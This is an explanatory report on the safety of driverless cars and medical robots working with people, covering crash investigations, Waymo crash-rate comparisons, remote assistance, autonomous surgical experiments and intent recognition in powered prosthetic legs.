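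The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The pause gave it time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator. After the pause, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

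The operator had looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. Over the whole trip, she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to keep operators attentive.

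Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the software reclassifies it.

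### Do external displays help?

Pedestrians also have to predict what the car will do next. Some designers have added lights, symbols or text to the outside of driverless cars to replace a driver's nod or wave. But early braking already signals what the car will do, much as legible motion signals a robot arm's goal, so a display is useful only if it adds information.

Suppose a pedestrian thinks an approaching car has a 50% chance of stopping, and the car is eight times as likely to slow visibly if it is going to stop as if it isn't. When she sees it slow down, her estimate rises to 89%. If a display she considers equally informative then lights up, her estimate rises to 98%, which may not change what she does. The display has more effect if it lights up before the car slows visibly, because she can then start crossing sooner.

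It is also more dangerous at that point. If the display shows that the car is stopping but the car keeps its speed, the two signals should cancel out and return her estimate of the chance that it will stop to 50%. Someone who has learned to treat that display as 100 times as likely on a stopping car as on one that isn't stopping would still be 93% sure that the car will stop.

Experiments have found that pedestrians may make little use of a vehicle's display or trust it too much. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Clamann, Aubert and Cummings ran a roadside study with a real van. Most people relied on their usual ways of judging traffic rather than on the display, although many thought driverless cars would need one. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people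 cross a virtual road repeatedly. Participants trusted the car more when it had a display, and they crossed earlier if the display lit up before the car began to brake. The first time the display lit up on a car that didn't stop, 35% of them walked into the road.

A display can also mislead someone it wasn't meant for. A "walk" sign on one car might encourage a pedestrian to step in front of a second car in the next lane. A message that the car is stopping describes only that car, but it still has to be accurate.

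### Crash rates compared with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. It compares Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and the miles people drove. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%), and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

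More recent figures on Waymo's website show 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than the benchmark for human drivers predicts. That is 56 fewer crashes, which implies about 9 instead of about 65.

Researchers outside Waymo have also found a large difference in crash rates. The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

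The hard part was deciding which crashes to count, because people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, while driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would be between about 59% and 75%. Errors in judging which crashes to count could matter more, but even if twice as many should have counted, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower.

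Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

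It is too early to compare deaths. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports a later total of 170 million miles. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have a 13% chance of having none.

### School buses, children and emergency scenes

US drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November 2025 to fix a fault that made its cars drive past such buses. Two weeks later, it received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused.

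Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to update their software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million violations in a year. But a single software fault can affect every car in a fleet until the company fixes it, whereas one driver passing a bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company with documented violations should stop operating, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo would have lost some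 business if it had temporarily stopped operating during school bus hours, but nobody would have needed to know whether the update had worked.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, says she got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries.

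A driving program can't track a child it can't see, but it can allow for the chance that one is there. According to NHTSA (2026), the clues that morning were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars during school drop-off. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 from 10 mph. The investigations are still open, so it isn't yet clear whether a careful human driver would have gone more slowly or stopped in time.

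At emergency scenes, a car has to give up its normal route and follow instructions. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the regulator has found a pattern of such interference and is demanding that the companies solve it. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked the road as an ambulance was heading to a mass shooting, until a police officer got in and drove the car away. The city's ambulance chief told CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*) that he didn't believe this had affected any patients, since the first crews had arrived within 57 seconds.

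### What remote assistants decide

When the software is unsure what to do, the car can contact a remote assistant, who sees its surroundings and answers a question or suggests a path. The assistant doesn't normally steer. Waymo (2026) gives a typical one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds, which would matter a lot for remote steering but makes little difference to a car that has stopped to wait for an answer.

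A wrong answer from a remote assistant can be worse than a slow one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin five weeks after the recall. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

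The car could have combined the assistant's answer with its own evidence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that its software was 90% sure the signals were active and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", there would still be a 16% chance that the signals were active. That is far too high to justify driving past children, and waiting for a second opinion would have taken perhaps a minute. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the assistant made the mistake or how the car weighed the answer.

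In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio can work if the cars need help rarely and at different times. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned would disclose how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies employ enough assistants.

### When many cars ask at once

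On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up and the delays added to the congestion.

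If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can deal with 140 requests a minute. If 1,500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits almost 11 minutes, even if the assistants handle no requests from other cities. It may then have to send another request at the next dark junction.

The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials said that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case.

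Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car that cannot interpret a situation, but it fails when the same event affects hundreds of cars. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some of the stalled cars were also blocking one another. Assistants who deal with each car separately may therefore clear a car to proceed before the one blocking it has moved.

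Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it won't help in a flood or an earthquake if the cars face situations that the update doesn't cover. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, one of the researchers behind the roadside display experiment, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. They could start by requiring each company to show how long its cars would wait if every one in a city requested help at once. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

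## How safe and reliable are medical robots as partners of clinicians and patients?

Most surgical robots cleared by US regulators move only when a surgeon steers them, and their reported failures are mainly equipment problems. Robots that perform steps of an operation on their own have succeeded in experiments on animals and animal tissue, but the experiments are too small to show how often such a robot would injure a patient. Powered artificial legs can recognise steady walking almost perfectly, but they are less reliable when the wearer moves onto stairs or a slope, which is when a mistake is most likely to cause a fall.

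People work with medical robots in three ways. A surgeon may steer the robot, watching through a camera and moving its instruments with hand controls. A surgeon may also supervise a robot that performs surgical steps itself, and intervene if something goes wrong. A patient may wear or steer the robot, as with a powered leg or the robot arm in the feeding experiment.

A robot doesn't need to infer a surgeon's goal when the surgeon steers it, but it has to identify the next step when it performs steps itself. A powered leg has a fraction of a second to predict whether its wearer will keep walking or go downstairs.

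### How much surgical robots decide for themselves

Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on scales adapted from those for driverless cars. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. They found 49 surgical robots that received clearance between 2015 and 2023, including 15 older ones whose makers had added features.

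| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | da Vinci, for keyhole surgery |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the particular patient | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for a new joint |
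| 4 and 5, high and full autonomy | Acts more independently, at level 5 without a surgeon | 0 | None |

These levels don't match the ones for cars. A driver may look away from the road at Level 3, but a surgeon using TSolution One watches the cutting tool throughout. Researchers also disagree about which levels to assign to robots. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, while ZME Science puts da Vinci at level 0, so a level is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from.

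The table counts types of robot, not operations. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, so steering probably accounts for more than 86% of operations.

Clearance is limited evidence of safety. For 44 of the 49 robots, the maker had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which can be done without testing the new device on patients. Lee and colleagues found clinical data for only 19 robots, although these included all three at level 3. They also warn that a series of small changes, each compared with the previous version, can produce a much more complex machine than the one the FDA originally assessed.

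### Guidance and barriers felt through the controls

A virtual fixture is a guide or barrier that exists only in the robot's software but that the surgeon can feel through the controls. It helps the surgeon steer more accurately without taking over the task.

A guide splits the surgeon's movement into a part along the planned path and a part across it, then reduces the second part:

$$v_{\text{tool}} = v_{\text{along}} + c\,v_{\text{across}}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1$$

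Suppose a surgeon tries to move a drill at 5 millimetres per second along the path and 2 across it. With *c* = 0.1, the drill moves across the path at only 0.2 millimetres per second. With *c* = 0 it can't leave the path, and with *c* = 1 there is no guidance.

A barrier pushes back harder the further the tool goes past a boundary. If the force grows by 2 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon whose tool is 3 millimetres past it feels 6 newtons, about the weight of a 600-gram object. The surgeon can still push through, which is useful if the boundary is in the wrong place.

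*Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes similar dental systems, in which the dentist holds the handpiece while a robot arm steadies it and limits its motion. A jaw keeps its shape, so a plan based on a scan remains valid as long as the robot tracks the jaw's position. The liver and bowel, by contrast, shift with every breath and change shape when an instrument pulls on them. If the robot's map is 2 millimetres off, a barrier that should stop a drill 1 millimetre before a nerve may let it go 1 millimetre into the nerve.

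In some operations, the barrier also has to change as the surgery progresses. To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon must cut the artery that supplies it, so a barrier around that artery must open at the right moment. If the software opens the barrier whenever it infers that the cutting step has begun, one wrong inference leaves the artery unprotected. Having the surgeon open the barrier with a separate pedal would avoid this.

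### What reports of harm can show

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed problems reported between 2000 and 2013 to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device incidents. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the study found 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million robotic procedures, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions.

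The most common specific problem was burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient, which accounted for 14.7% of reports. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, instruments activating unintentionally for 8.6%, and system or software errors for 5%.

From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 procedures. Nobody knows what share of injuries was reported, so this figure is not an injury rate. Manufacturers have to report serious problems they learn about, but doctors and patients can choose whether to. If only one injury in ten was reported, the true figure would be over 800 per 100,000. If news coverage made people twice as likely to report, the number of reports would double even though surgery was no more dangerous.

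A report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, since some patients would have died or suffered the same injury in an ordinary operation. To find out whether the robot adds risk, researchers would need to record every complication in similar patients who had either robotic or ordinary surgery.

The study is also old. Surgeons now perform more da Vinci procedures in one year than all the robotic procedures in those 14 years, and they use newer instruments in different types of operation. Later analyses cover narrower areas. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 problems in reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, 304 of them hardware failures during the operation. In gynaecology, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes instrument malfunctions between 2010 and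 2020 that mainly involved accessories rather than the robot itself.

In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) attributed 31 complications above the mildest grade since 2014 to robotic staplers. They point out that calculating a complication rate would require knowing how often surgeons use the staplers. The rate would be about one in 320 if there had been 10,000 uses, but about one in 32,000 if there had been a million.

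These reports contain little evidence about goal recognition because most of the robots don't attempt it. A low number of software errors in robots steered by surgeons doesn't show that a robot would choose the next step safely itself.

### When the surgeon sits away from the table

A surgeon using da Vinci sits at a console with their face in a viewer, while an assistant beside the patient changes instruments and clears away fluid. In an ordinary operation, the assistant can often tell what the surgeon needs from a glance or an outstretched hand. With da Vinci, the assistant can watch the instruments on a screen but has to rely more on speech. An instruction such as "Move that back" may be ambiguous when neither person can see where the other is looking.

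The database is poorly suited to detecting such misunderstandings, because a request that the surgeon had to repeat rarely leads to a device report, even if it delayed the operation by a minute at a bad time. Researchers would have to observe whole operations and record what caused each interruption and what happened next. Simply counting interruptions could mislead, because an assistant who interrupts to say that an instrument is touching the liver may have prevented an injury.

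Equipment failures can also become teamwork problems. Teams had to interrupt the procedure in 10.4% of the events that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied. They switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of events, restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%, with some events counted more than once. To switch technique, the team removes the robot's instruments while the surgeon leaves the console and prepares to operate at the table. This involves several people and could take minutes, so teams need to practise it.

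Automation may reduce the number of spoken requests. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that moved the camera throughout complete operations in living subjects, based on the phase, step and action it recognised. It gave a consistently better view than a human assistant and was associated with a lower workload. If the software replaces the assistant, though, one fewer person will be there to notice when something is wrong.

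The team also needs to know when an automated function is active and what it can't do. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends stating each function's required conditions, its uncertainty, how it hands over control and who supervises it. This should help prevent the kind of mode confusion that drivers experience, if the people at the table receive the same information as the surgeon.

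### Recognising what a surgeon is doing

Anyone watching an operation usually knows the overall goal, such as removing the gallbladder. A robot has to infer the current step, so its candidate goals are the steps the surgeon might be working on.

The smallest unit of a surgical procedure is a gesture, a purposeful movement such as pushing a needle through tissue. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) describes actions as combinations of an instrument, a verb and a target, such as a grasper pulling the gallbladder. A sequence of actions forms a phase. A surgeon-steered robot already records how its instruments move, which can help software recognise gestures. To recognise phases, software generally uses video from inside the patient.

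A neural network typically converts each video frame into a list of visual features, and a second network uses the features from recent frames to estimate the phase. This is harder for a robot that has to act during the operation than for a program that analyses a recording afterwards, because the robot can't use what happens later.

A single action can be misleading about which phase an operation is in. *Surg-R1* (2026), which presents a surgical reasoning model, reports that general models often label the dissection phase as retraction because an instrument is pulling tissue. The surgeon is pulling the tissue to expose what has to be cut. Different phases can also share an action. In a gastric bypass, the surgeon may close a stapler while making the new stomach pouch or while joining it to the intestine.

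*Surg-R1* reports 80.9% accuracy for its own model on a standard set of gallbladder operations and 49.9% on gastric bypasses. Gemini 3.0 Pro reached about 52% on the gallbladder operations, and GPT-5.1 reached 29% on the bypasses. If accuracy is the share of time with the right label, 80.9% leaves almost 8 minutes of a 40-minute operation mislabelled. That may be acceptable for indexing a video, but a robot that holds a blade would have to identify which minutes are mislabelled. A model trained for a single type of operation may do better than these general models.

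Accuracy can also fall in another hospital, where the camera, the instruments and the surgeons' habits are different. *Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere* (2025) adapts a general model to a new hospital using a few labelled examples and a graph of how the phases follow one another, which takes much less work than training a new model. The hospital would still need to test the adapted model on separate operations, preferably ones performed by surgeons whose work wasn't among the examples.

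### The gallbladder experiments

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a da Vinci robot that chose and performed surgical steps itself. It completed part of a gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had seen before, and nobody intervened.

Axel Krieger, who led the research, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot performed the second of three main parts of a gallbladder removal. It had to place three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each between the clips. The test did not include separating the gallbladder from the liver or taking it out, although some reports said that the robot had removed the gallbladders.

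The system has two levels. Every 3 seconds, a planner uses the latest camera images to write an instruction in ordinary language, for example to place the second clip on the left tube. A second network turns the instruction into about 2 seconds of movement. If the planner detects a mistake, it sends a correction instead, such as "move the right gripper away from me".

The researchers trained both networks on recordings of people operating the robot on more than 30 gallbladders. *SRT-H* (2025), the project's website, reports about 18,000 demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports 16,000. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned an instrument and then showed how to recover. The robot therefore learned to correct mistakes the researchers had anticipated, but it may not recover from others.

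Such recoveries matter because this part of the operation has 17 steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 17 only 84% of the time. In the tests, it corrected itself an average of about six times per gallbladder. In one video, the clip applier reaches around both tubes, and the planner redirects it to only one.

People also corrected the robot aloud, but only during training. In Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025), Krieger said the robot sometimes announced it was about to cut the left artery when it should have placed a clip. The researchers told it not to cut, and used such corrections to improve it.

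The planner predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and chose the right correction 70% of the time. It makes 100 predictions in five minutes, so about three would be wrong. Many such errors are harmless because the planner can change its instruction 3 seconds later, but a premature cut can cause bleeding. If asking the surgeon to confirm a cut takes 5 seconds and controlling the bleeding from a wrong one takes 20 minutes, the robot should cut without asking only when it is more than 99.6% sure, even counting only the time lost. Asking before both cuts would add just 10 seconds.

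Eight successes also don't establish a high success rate. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. The tested robot also needed someone to load clips and change instruments while it paused. In a small comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the researchers ran it slowly so that they could intervene.

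### From dead tissue to living animals

A dead organ doesn't bleed, move with breathing or show whether a wound heals. The researchers used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot coped with the changed appearance, but this didn't test whether it could respond in time to an artery that keeps bleeding. The cameras on the robot's wrists are also too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

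Krieger's group had already used a different robot to stitch together the intestines of live pigs, but the tissue was specially marked and the surgery required extensive preparation. When Krieger described the gallbladder experiments in 2025, he said the next step was to test the new system on live pigs.

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a robot with a learned policy had completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits. It learned from 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four other rabbits with hand-held instruments fitted with sensors. The surgeon put the robot's instruments in place, then the robot grasped and lifted the appendix, approached it with a second instrument and cut it with electric current. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped the robot at the handover because one of its arms was in an awkward position, and the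 surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key because the robot couldn't identify the phases reliably. The robot's movement program had access to only the last 0.2 seconds, which wasn't enough to tell whether the robot was approaching the appendix for the first time or had already lifted it. A second program was meant to supply the phase by analysing the video, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among four phases (25%).

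Yee and colleagues simulated how the robot performs when it is given the wrong phase of the operation, with 16 runs for each version. When given the correct phase, the robot lifted the appendix and closed its second instrument on the right tissue in 13 runs, and an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point in 3. When the phase came from a program trained on video of surgeons rehearsing the operation on dead rabbits, the robot succeeded in 4 runs and the dangerous strain occurred in 8. With a program trained on the simulator's own images, it succeeded in 6.

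The phase program could only move forwards, because the phases always come in the same order. This stopped it from switching back and forth, but also made errors permanent. If it made five estimates a second, each with a 1% chance of advancing it too soon, the chance of at least one such error within 10 seconds would be about 40%. In tests on a dead rabbit, the real program typically reached the final phase within 10.6 seconds. A program that could return to an earlier phase when the evidence changed would be less vulnerable to these errors, though it might take longer to settle on a phase.

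Developers who chose a version by the usual test, its error in predicting the surgeon's movements in recorded operations, would have chosen the least safe one. As the researchers let more of the image-processing network adapt to the task, this error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs with dangerous strain rose from 6% to 69%.

The experiment used only four rabbits, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four operations took place on one day, so the experiment can't show how the robot would perform in another hospital. The animals' survival is encouraging, but a week is too short to rule out later complications.

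*US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026) describes another 2026 experiment with live animals, in which surgeons remotely operated a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two pigs. UC San Diego quotes one of the surgeons as saying that this is as precise as using a conventional surgical robot and much cheaper, but two pigs are too few to confirm that. Because a person decided every movement, the experiment also does not show whether a robot can recognise the next step in an operation.

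### Inferring how a patient wants to move

A powered leg has to infer its wearer's intention at almost every step. Electrodes on the skin detect the electrical activity of muscles, which starts shortly before movement. Motion sensors measure the leg's speed and angle, and load sensors detect when the foot is on the ground. After an above-knee amputation, the calf muscles on that side are missing, so the electrodes can only record from the muscles that remain.

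A program combines these signals to recognise the type of movement, such as level walking, climbing stairs or walking down a ramp. A second program then controls the joints to suit that movement. For example, level walking may require a push from the ankle, while going downstairs requires the knee to bend in a controlled way.

Suppose 2% of a person's steps are the first step down a staircase. A pattern of muscle activity and leg angle occurs in 70% of those steps and 3% of others. If the leg detects the pattern, the probability of stairs rises from 2% to 32% by Bayes' rule.

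A kitchen robot could wait when its confidence was only 32%, but the robotic leg has to choose a mode before the foot lands. If missing a staircase is four times as harmful as switching to stair mode on level ground, the leg should switch whenever the probability of stairs exceeds 20%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should switch only when the probability exceeds 50%.

Signals from the healthy leg can provide earlier evidence of a change in walking. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* combines signals from both legs, because people coordinate their legs when they switch between kinds of walking. If the healthy leg steps down first, the artificial leg can prepare before it reaches the stairs. However, the wearer has to put sensors on a leg that otherwise needs no device.

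Muscle signals also change over time, for instance when the skin sweats or an electrode shifts. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* describes a program that adapts to such changes while someone uses a powered leg. In the first test session, it was about as accurate as one that didn't adapt. In later sessions, it quickly recovered its accuracy when the signals changed. The researchers also measured how unstable people felt, since accuracy alone doesn't show how a mistake affects the wearer.

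### Which recognition errors disturb balance

*A Locomotion Intent Prediction System Based on Multi-Sensor Fusion* reports an average accuracy of about 99.5% or higher during steady movement. At 99.5%, a robotic leg that makes one decision per step would still make 25 errors a day if its wearer took 5,000 steps. The system did worse when people changed from one kind of movement to another. If the leg with the sensors went first, the system couldn't reliably detect a change between level walking and descending a ramp in time.

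Errors during such changes, for example at the top of a staircase, are generally more dangerous than errors during steady walking, though the latter are harder for the wearer to anticipate and more frustrating. An overall accuracy figure can hide frequent errors during changes because most steps are steady. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 steps are changes, and the leg gets 10 of them wrong and makes 15 errors in the remaining 4,950. Its overall accuracy is still 99.5%, even though it fails at one change in five.

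*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review, describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (not the group that analysed takeover times) deliberately caused such errors by making a powered above-knee prosthesis use the wrong type of movement at chosen moments. The effect on the wearer's balance depended strongly on when in the step the error occurred and how much it changed the leg's mechanical work. Confusing level walking with a gentle ramp may hardly matter, because the leg moves similarly for both, but confusing level walking with going downstairs can make the wearer fall.

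*Adaptive estimation of continuous gait phase based on capacitive sensors* argues that errors are more serious while the foot is on the ground than while the leg swings forward. This is plausible because a leg in the air isn't supporting the wearer. But an error late in the swing could still leave the foot in the wrong position when it lands.

Some apparent errors come from the way researchers label the data. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* tested people with bone-anchored artificial legs, and an observer marked each change of movement by hand. When the researchers allowed a longer period around each mark, the error rate fell for every participant, so some of the apparent errors had been differences in timing. But a long period can also hide a real delay, such as when a leg detects stairs too late to help with the first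 step.

An exoskeleton fits around an existing limb, so the results for artificial legs may not apply. A wearer with some strength can resist a wrong movement, much as people resist a robot arm that reaches for the wrong cup. Someone with paralysed legs can't, and may need crutches or a frame to stay upright, so a recognition error that might only annoy a stronger wearer could make them fall.

### Who can stop a mistake in time

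The three ways of working with medical robots need different safeguards, mainly because a surgical robot can usually stop safely and a walking person can't.

| | Surgeon steers | Surgeon supervises | Patient wears the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the next step | The surgeon | The robot, or the surgeon by pressing a key | The device, from the wearer's signals, or the wearer with a manual control |
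| How a person can stop a mistake | Stop moving the controls | Speak, press a button or take over | Resist the movement or hold on to something |
| What the machine can do if unsure | Leave the decision to the surgeon | Pause and ask | Choose the movement that is least harmful if wrong |
| Useful limits that ignore the inferred goal | Barriers around fixed structures | Limits on position, speed and electric current | Limits on joint force and sudden changes |

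A supervising surgeon may have very little time to react to a mistake. The instruments in the rabbit experiment could move at up to 50 millimetres per second, so an instrument could have travelled 5 centimetres if a surgeon took one second to react. Surgeons may also pay less attention after many successful operations, as drivers do with partly automated cars. Hospitals could test this by planting mistakes in simulated operations.

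Yee and colleagues therefore added safeguards beyond the surgeon's reactions. The robot could switch on the cutting current only if its request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's safety switch allowed it. The robot would also stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point. The largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 millimetres. These safeguards reduce the risk of accidental activation and of damage at the entry point. They don't check whether the jaws have closed on the appendix or on a piece of bowel, so the surgeon still has to look before the cut.

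Many commercial powered legs also let the wearer select the type of movement manually. Automatic recognition would be more convenient, but the review of control strategies suggests that manufacturers prefer manual selection for safety reasons. Manual selection works for someone who stops at the top of a staircase and switches mode before stepping down, but it can't help someone who doesn't notice a kerb. For small changes such as a gentle slope, a leg can adjust automatically with little risk, because an error changes its movement only slightly.
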